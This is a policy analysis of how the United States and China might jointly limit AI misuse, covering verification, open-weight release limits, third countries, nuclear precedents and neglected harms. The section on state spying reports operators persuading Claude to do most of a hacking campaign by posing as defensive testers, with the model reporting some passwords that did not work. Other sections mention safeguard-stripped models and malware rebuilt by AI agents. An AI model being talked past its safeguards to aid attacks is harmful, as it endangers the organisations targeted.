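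Neither country is likely to give the other's experts such access. Amodei paired his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a halt to chip sales to China. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing would therefore weigh the proposal's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. He also said that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories.

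A more realistic arrangement would let each country choose its own evaluators and share only their conclusions with the other. The evaluators could use the same form to report which tests they ran, how long they had and whether the developer refused any request. This would protect trade secrets, but each government would have to trust people chosen by its rival. American officials might reasonably wonder whether a Chinese evaluator could publicly contradict the authorities, and Chinese officials might question the independence of an American evaluator whose largest customers are the companies it examines.

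The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise called managed access. During some inspections, a country may cover sensitive equipment or remove confidential papers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in other ways. An AI inspector could similarly ask a model questions without seeing its code. This would be enough to test the model's abilities, but it would not show whether the laboratory had another model on a different server.

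Checks on closed models depend on what the developer promises. If it promises to keep certain safeguards switched on, foreign testers can use its service as customers and see which requests it refuses, which exposes almost nothing confidential. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese testers would need special accounts, and the developer could give those accounts a safer version of the model if it recognised them. Ordinary accounts would be a fairer test, but American companies already work hard to find and close hidden Chinese accounts because of distillation.

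It is much harder to verify that a laboratory has not secretly trained a dangerous model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of possible checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Together they might detect a large undeclared training run, but they could also expose the location and use of computing clusters, including military ones. The researchers warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or still need serious testing.

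The two governments could limit the publication of weights without waiting for those technologies. They could announce which models are under review, record their hashes and see whether a developer publishes anything before the review ends. Cheating would still be possible through private sales or staged leaks, but neither country could easily publish a popular open-weight model without the other noticing.

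### Which technical work rivals can share

Cooperation on safety can help a rival. Research that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, and a joint project gives each side a chance to collect information about the other's laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on how far each kind of work could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

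Both countries must understand a verification method well enough to trust it, so they have less reason to keep its design secret. Their engineers could develop a joint testing computer without connecting either country's best model to it. They would share the design of its security features, but not what those features protect.

A protocol is a procedure that others can follow. It might explain how to isolate an AI agent before a cyber test, who can stop the test and which records to keep. If, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had given Chinese laboratories a detailed account of how it isolates agents, those laboratories might have avoided a similar accident. The account would also have revealed something about OpenAI's systems, so the company would probably have removed program names and other identifying details.

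Dangerous questions and working attack code are less suitable for sharing by the same standards. A government could safely tell its rival that it tests whether a model can help a novice make a toxin, but sharing the full test would advance the ability to make toxins and reveal what the government's experts know. The "best practices" that Bessent promised to exchange are mostly the safer kind of information. Officials should still decide in advance which parts of a test can be discussed, since engineers talking informally could easily reveal too much.

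In 1988, American and Soviet scientists tested verification methods together by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and comparing ways of estimating their size. This helped settle doubts about a treaty the two countries had signed in 1974 but did not ratify until 1990. American and Chinese testers could try something similar with an old open-weight model. Each team would examine the model on the joint computer, then repeat the test on the public copy to see whether the results matched. Neither side would reveal a new model, and any flaw in the computer's protection would do little damage.

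The AI experiment would have to move much faster than the nuclear one. That treaty was ratified sixteen years after it was signed, while the capability lag is now about half a year. This favours small methods the two countries can use immediately, such as hashes and common reporting forms, over a complete system that might arrive after several more generations of models.

### What happened after the 2015 pledge

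The clearest precedent for a US-China limit on harmful computer activity is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015. Under it, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security, so either country could still hack the other's defence ministry without violating it. It also did not provide for inspections or automatic penalties.

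In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that breaches it attributed to groups based in China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had started in 2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye saw the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's visit.

Several other events could explain the timing. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, American newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions over such theft, which gave Beijing a strong reason to compromise before Xi arrived. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing military hackers under closer central control, which would have made it harder for soldiers to keep stealing secrets for private customers.

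Some of the decline may not have been real, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some hackers may have become better at hiding. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the promise, starting the next day. So the promise did not end commercial hacking, though it may have reduced it.

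The improvement did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The following month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers to reach those companies' customers, much as the ConnectWise attackers did in 2026. Beijing denied the accusations.

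One explanation is that the work had moved from the army to the intelligence service, whose hackers were more skilled and harder to detect. Another, compatible with the first, is that China had less reason to cooperate once the trade war began in 2018. The threat of sanctions had discouraged China from breaking its promise. When the United States imposed heavy tariffs for broader reasons, including the theft of technology, China had less left to gain by keeping it.

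A limit on publishing dangerous weights would be much easier to monitor than the 2015 promise. Investigators took months or years to link intrusions to the Chinese government, and Beijing could still deny responsibility. If Z.ai published a model during an agreed review period, the release would be widely known within hours and neither government could dispute it, though they might argue about whether the model was dangerous.

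Enforcement at home would be harder, however. In 2015, Xi had to restrain people who mostly worked for the state. Under a limit on release, Beijing would have to restrain private companies that attracted foreign customers because their models were open, and Washington would have to restrain developers that Trump has so far asked only for voluntary cooperation. Each government would probably need a binding domestic rule before the other could rely on its promise.

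The 2015 case also suggests that a penalty should apply only when a specific promise is broken. If Washington threatened to withdraw a laboratory's chip licence only for publishing a model during a review, the laboratory would have a clear reason to wait. It would have much less reason if it could also lose the licence over a dispute about soybeans. Keeping licences separate from trade disputes would be difficult while the same officials negotiate both.

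Even a limit that broke down after two or three years could be useful. At the rate Z.ai released models in 2026, it would cover a dozen or more from that company alone and give defenders some extra time to prepare for the few that turned out to be dangerous.

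## Developers and governments outside the two-country talks

American and Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that people download, so a release limit that both governments enforced would cover most of the supply. But a criminal needs only one capable model, and developers in France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights. Companies in many other countries adapt or host Chinese models.

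### How much of the supply the two governments could reach

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. The table gives its figures for downloads and derivatives, which are models made by training an existing model further. The figures for models with their safeguards removed come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

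| Measure | Chinese origin | American origin | Other origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads to March 2026 | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (36%) | Europe: 163 million (8%) |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Europe: 4% |
| Redistributed models without safeguards | 38% | 57%, including other Western countries | 1%, plus 4% unidentified |

The two countries account for 92 percent of the downloads. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Lambert and Brand sort developers into only three regions. Their list has no Korean or Emirati developers and counts AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American. Most redistributed models without safeguards are derived from Western models, even though Chinese models are more popular overall. A deal that restrained only Chinese developers would miss more than half of these redistributed models.

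Neither government can do much about the people who alter models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Hugging Face (2026) also estimates that models from individuals or groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on its platform. If someone uploads an altered Qwen model under a pseudonym, officials may not know whom to contact.

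People who modify released models still depend on the original developers. If Alibaba kept its next model private, they could keep altering the old one but could not easily give it the new model's abilities. The two governments therefore have far more influence over the next generation of models than over the copies already in circulation.

How much time the United States and China would gain through restraint depends on how capable the best model from elsewhere is, even if few people use it. Restraint also becomes hard to sustain if an outsider is likely to release a model similar to those being held back, as in the earlier example of mutual limits.

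### How close Mistral Large 4 came

The best recent test is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It published them on 29 October, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

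Large 4 is close to the leading open models but generally behind them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that, by Mistral's account, it is the best Western open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Chinese open models score higher. In an early programming test, the preview trailed GPT-6 Astra, an American closed model, as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out in July, so on that test Mistral was nearly three months behind a Chinese competitor.

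Its cyber abilities seem stronger. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Large 4 placed in the top five of Artificial Analysis's index of how well models fix security flaws. Mistral also says the model solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. That comparison measures willingness more than skill, but it is still relevant to proliferation because an attacker may prefer a willing model to a more capable one that refuses.

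Before publishing Large 4, Mistral gave cybersecurity experts and government authorities a less restricted version to test for three weeks, a week longer than Z.ai had waited with GLM-5.3. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can try to train away the refusals. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told reporters that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He considers this an advantage because it also means nobody can cut users off.

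If Washington and Beijing had both held back models like Kimi K3 in July, a comparable French model might still have appeared by the end of the year. But the French developer Mistral can learn from the models its Chinese competitors publish, so holding those models back might have slowed Mistral too. A reasonable guess is that the two governments could have gained a few months' delay without France's participation.

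France may also be reluctant to help. Mistral signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January, and many Europeans see the company as their best chance to depend less on American and Chinese technology. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed recent warnings from American AI executives about threats to humanity as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

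### How models travel through third countries

Many governments that want a national model start with a Chinese one. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 uses DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Japanese laboratory Abeja built another model on Qwen, with money from the government programme that also funded Rakuten's, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen too. A Chinese limit on open release would affect these national programmes, and the Japanese and Singaporean governments would want a say in it.

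Cloud companies also spread models by running them for customers who lack the necessary chips. In August, Mistral began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its own customers. Mistral can see those customers' requests and close their accounts, but Z.ai may never know about the requests. An agreement that made American and Chinese developers check their customers would therefore not cover hosts in other countries, though police there could still ask the hosts for records.

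Download sites are easier for the two governments to influence. Hugging Face is an American company, and ModelScope, the main Chinese alternative, belongs to Alibaba. Washington and Beijing could agree that both sites should promptly remove a model found to be dangerous, though this would mainly hinder casual wrongdoers.

### The supermarket attacks and Iran's alleged use of a Chinese model

Hostile governments can use published models too, and Washington and Beijing may disagree about which governments to stop. In October 2026, hackers broke into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and at the public blood bank. The controllers were online so that contractors could check temperatures remotely. The hackers started endless defrosting cycles and switched off the temperature alarms.

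French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, is investigating Shahid Kaveh, one of the Guard's cyber units, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型*. Her reported evidence includes the unit's use of Persian and internet addresses that led to Iran, but not an AI model.

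Bessent added in a speech on 12 November that the attackers had used "a Chinese model", and he called the combination of Iran and Chinese AI probably the worst of all worlds, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He said 150 shops were affected. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that he did not name the model, and he offered no public evidence for the claim.

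Chinese state media rejected Bessent's remarks as a smear. In Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, objects that the remarks came without technical evidence and accuses Washington of politicising cybersecurity. Hu is right about the evidence, but the public record doesn't show whether the hackers used a Chinese model, and an attack through a poorly protected web page may not have required AI.

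Even if Bessent is right, Beijing could help only if the Iranian unit paid a Chinese company for an online service. Beijing would have little reason to order a search of that company's records, since China has used trade to support Iran even during the American war on it. The US and China may share an interest in keeping models from terrorists, but keeping them from Iran is mainly an American and European aim.

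Defence is a more promising subject. On 28 October, before Bessent's speech, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the supermarket attacks. The ministry advised companies to use strong passwords, connect fewer industrial controllers to outside networks and switch off remote access they do not need. American officials could recommend the same steps without agreeing with Beijing about who was to blame.

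### Bodies that could extend a deal

Several international bodies could carry a US-China agreement to other countries. None combines broad membership with a rule that stops a dangerous release.

| Body | Members | Powers over misuse |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founders, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the US | Promotes cooperation and has announced no power to inspect or punish |
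| Network of national AI safety institutes | Founders include the US, UK, EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China | Compares test methods and cannot block a release |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 27 countries, but the rules cover any developer that offers a model there | The European Commission can demand information, impose fines and restrict a model |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, including the US and China, which both have vetoes | Can bind every country but has no binding rule on AI misuse |
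| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Assesses risks and gives no orders |

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the newest international AI body, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Arab 48 counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, so WAICO could reach governments that Western bodies do not. Beijing could ask members to adopt a shared test for AI systems before their release.

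So far, China has mostly offered these countries access to AI. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire describes WAICO as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, but adds that such an institution can also ration it.

The network of safety institutes has more technical experience. It began in 2024 and changed its name in 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two members, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3. The network could help other countries repeat tests that American and Chinese experts agree on, but each member would still depend on its own government to act on a bad result.

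The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The law exempts freely licensed open models from some duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

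EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter (one the model uses at each step) for each token of text. Mistral's Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold at around 32 trillion tokens. Recent large models have trained on amounts in this range, and Mistral's documents do not make clear how Large 4 is classified. Large 4, Europe's best open model, may therefore be exempt from the EU's strictest duties.

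The UN has the broadest reach but needs the two governments' consent to make binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council in September that countries could start with small agreements everyone might accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and later add ways to verify compliance. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump had just told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. While that remains US policy, a binding resolution is unlikely.

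### What the nuclear precedent offers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows how an agreement between two rivals can become a rule for most of the world. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 1965, the United States submitted a draft treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the UN General Assembly. They disagreed about a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

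The United States dropped the plan for the fleet, and by late 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had privately agreed on the central wording. The nuclear powers would promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and the other members would promise not to acquire them. In August 1967, the two governments submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

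Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes that strengthened their rights to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert civilian material to weapons.

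Nuclear exporters needed rules beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974, India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement that sets common conditions for exports. China joined in 2004 but kept building reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept the inspections the group requires. China argued that contracts made before it joined allowed this.

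Neither arrangement dealt properly with private sellers. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and used a Malaysian factory to make some of the parts. After the network was exposed, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every country, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also control exports that could help such attempts. A committee reviews what countries have done but cannot punish them.

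The political sequence that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could work for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty during the Vietnam War, when their relations were arguably worse than US-China relations are now. They agreed because both would be less safe if more countries had nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could likewise start with a short text about the few models both consider dangerous and leave inspections, the hardest question, for later.

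National laws like those required by Resolution 1540 are the easiest to apply to AI, because they target people who sell or use dangerous technology and do not depend on recovering it. Every country could outlaw selling AI hacking services to criminals, which would help against ARTEX operators in places such as Cambodia. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, already requires its members to outlaw the sale of programs designed mainly for breaking into computers. China signed it at the opening ceremony, but the United States did not.

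Resolution 1540 might already cover some AI models. It applies to technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce weapons of mass destruction. If a government listed a model's weights because the model could help make a biological weapon, it could argue that the resolution requires it to control exports of those weights. Models that help only with cyberattacks would be outside the resolution's scope.

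The NPT's inspections would be much harder to reproduce for AI. The IAEA assumes that a bomb might require about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh such material, and if someone steals some, less remains. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 is a file of about 1,000 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can copy in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original intact, so an inspector who found it would learn nothing about other copies.

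Training a frontier model requires scarce chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines used to make the most advanced ones. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could therefore form a group to set common conditions for large training projects, as American chip rules already try to do in some third countries. The group would have little influence over models that developers had already published.

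A ban on publishing an AI model would also have to meet a stricter standard than nuclear nonproliferation. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although alliances and the cost of the weapons may explain this as well as the treaty does. A similarly small number of exceptions would defeat a ban on publishing a model, because one published copy can supply everyone.

### Who gets to make the rules

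António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. On this view, a rule written by two governments lacks legitimacy because it affects people who had no part in making it. The leaders' meetings in Shenzhen in November, where Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, strengthened this objection. Smaller countries feared that the three men would make decisions without consulting them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

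Limits on open models would have drawbacks for these countries. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models make up 60.5 percent of the open-weight use in research papers that rely on a single model family. Under a ban, a university in Ethiopia could lose a tool it cannot afford to replace, while American companies that sell closed models might even gain. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

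Countries that see an AI agreement as a way for the United States and China to protect their lead might welcome developers that want to avoid it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar objection. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. Brazil made the same complaint and did not join until 1998.

But a broader agreement without the United States and China would achieve even less. If every other country banned the release of dangerous weights, American and Chinese developers could still publish the most capable open models, and people everywhere could download them. Either government could also veto a binding UN resolution. Negotiating a text with all countries would take time too. The NPT took almost five years from the first drafts to its entry into force, about ten times the present capability lag.

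The two governments could start with a narrow limit and invite others to change it, as the non-nuclear countries changed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To make joining worthwhile, Washington and Beijing could offer approved researchers and hospitals in other countries access to withheld models through a monitored service. This would answer Pakistan's concern better than a simple ban, although users would again depend on a foreign company that could cut them off.

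France should be among the first countries the United States and China approach, because the French developer Mistral could otherwise shorten any delay they achieved in the spread of dangerous AI systems. France did not join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but it announced in 1968 that it would behave as though it had joined. It could make a similar promise about dangerous model weights without signing a text that the United States and China had written.

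## Harms that the talks are likely to leave out

Even if France and other countries joined a US-China agreement, it would cover only the harms that Washington and Beijing are willing to discuss. So far, their officials have mostly spoken in public about cyberattacks, AI agents that escape control, testing before release and human control over military decisions. They have said little about biological weapons and even less about fraud, their own hacking, or the surveillance and military systems that companies in both countries sell to other governments.

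### Why a harm drops off the agenda

Governments rarely offer to negotiate about their own conduct. Before the September talks, Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and Chinese distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). It also worried that a Chinese developer might build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. One American proposal would ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. That would restrain companies and criminals, but it wouldn't require either government to stop anything it does. The talks are unlikely to cover harms that one of the governments causes or that earn money for its companies.

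The talks are also likely to leave out other harms because the two governments mean different things by the same words. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel gives the example of Xi's call in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official might mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. China's binding rules for public AI services also include "content governance", according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A Chinese regulator could call a chatbot's description of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square harmful, while an American one would call it free speech.

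A harm can also consist of many cases that are each too small to report. According to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), the two governments have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to concern national security. If criminals used cloned voices to steal $5,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners, the total loss would be $500 million, as much as a very serious cyberattack might cost, but no single theft would justify notifying Beijing.

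### Biological misuse

These reasons do not explain why biology is nearly absent from the public record. Neither government would benefit from a terrorist having a dangerous virus, and an epidemic would be serious enough to report. Experts also rate the subject highly. Kimmel asked former participants in official US-China dialogues and people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models ranked near the top, as did biosecurity controls on models. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one of the unofficial dialogues, discusses biological risks as a shared concern in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

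The September summit texts do not mention biology, and neither does The Straits Times' account of Bessent's November speech. Officials may have raised it privately. Cyberattacks are easier to discuss in public because they have victims, dates and repair costs, whereas nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. The Treasury's focus on banks probably adds to the emphasis on cyberattacks.

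The known cases of possible misuse are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could help with weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports. In one case, Claude supplied information because the user was studying attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*. A foreign government that receives a short notice about such a case will probably be no better able to judge the user's intentions than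 the company, which has a record of the whole conversation.

Suspicion between the two governments makes such notices riskier to send. In his NTI article, Nathan Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that distrust in one area spreads to others. American officials have questioned whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Chinese officials have called for an investigation of the American military laboratory at Fort Detrick. Either government can easily take a question about a worrying experiment as another accusation.

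How much AI helps with such work is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public experiment to test this with beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the internet. The others could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

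Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on some smaller measures. It succeeded more often at growing human cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent) and finished about six days sooner. The researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI slightly hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people how to handle cells.

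Few people finished the core tasks, so even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and their users are improving.

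Trained biologists may gain more from AI than beginners do. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, since a beginner may fail for lack of laboratory skills that an experienced virologist has.

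The evidence on open-weight models is mostly about which requests they refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 rejected requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. GLM-5.2 showed a similar weakness in CAISI's tests. Its general ability roughly matches that of a closed model released several months after the trial with beginners, so anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable than those the beginners used. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with such a model, so its effect on real biological work is unknown.

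Testing a model by itself may also miss part of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that neither shows separately. Washington and Beijing could discuss how to test such combinations without exchanging the dangerous test questions. They could also compare how DNA companies screen orders. Trump has shown some interest in the wider subject, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

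### Spying and sabotage by the two states

Neither government has offered to stop using AI against the other. The best-known case is the Claude spying campaign of 2025, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The operators got Claude to help by claiming that it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

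Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this approach has spread to every class of attacker it studied. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

China-linked groups are using open models too. Lee reports that, according to the Taiwanese company TeamT5, state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and writing malware. He also describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but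 did not say who was responsible.

There is much less public evidence of American operations. In November 2025, Forbes reported that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that automates offensive cyber operations. Congress had set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations a few months earlier. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, but did not say that AI was involved.

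The small number of public cases is weak evidence of how much the United States does, because most of the companies that publish detailed reports on hackers are American or from allied countries, and some sell their products to the US government. An American developer that found a secret US operation in its records would probably not announce it.

Both governments have strong reasons to keep spying on each other and preparing for sabotage. Through spying, each learns what the other's laboratories and armed forces can do, and this knowledge becomes more valuable as AI improves. The ability to sabotage the other's systems gives each government options in a war. In 2024, American officials said that Chinese hackers had hidden in American power, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States is widely believed to have helped create Stuxnet, a program that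 damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. A government that gave up such access would have no reliable way to check that its rival had done the same. Even the 2015 pledge did not cover spying for national security.

This omission matters for proliferation because states can lose control of their tools. In 2017, someone published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed. North Korean hackers used it a month later in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An AI agent that a government builds to hack power stations could reach criminals in the same way.

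A ban on spying is unrealistic, but the two countries could build on an existing rule against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. It is one of the voluntary rules for governments that a UN group, including American and Chinese experts, agreed on in 2015. Washington and Beijing could apply it to AI by promising never to release an agent that can choose its own targets among hospitals or power stations. Neither could verify that the other was keeping the promise, but both would benefit from keeping it, since an agent that spread too far could also hit their own networks.

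### Fraud, sexual imagery and political manipulation

AI-assisted fraud is already common. In 2025, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. The real total is probably higher because some victims do not report the crime and others never learn that the voice or photograph was fake. Anthropic's September report describes how the operators of a network of fake dating apps and a shop for stolen payment cards used Claude.

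Both governments want to stop such crimes, but they do not always work together. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, a Chinese-born businessman, with running forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency then accused the United States of stealing the bitcoin by hacking. In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Bessent's Treasury had imposed sanctions on Chen's company, so the officials who run the AI talks already know the subject. They could ask for joint action against the gangs without sending an incident notice for each victim.

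AI-generated sexual imagery has grown even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A government is unlikely to notify its rival about a single image of this kind, even if it badly hurts the person shown.

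The two countries disagree less about AI-generated sexual images than about most other harms. An American law of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. China bans all pornography and requires labels on AI-generated content. But neither approach can stop someone from making sexual images at home with an open-weight model. To address that, developers would have to remove sexual images of children from the training data and test the model before publishing it. The governments could add these precautions to their exchange on testing with little political risk.

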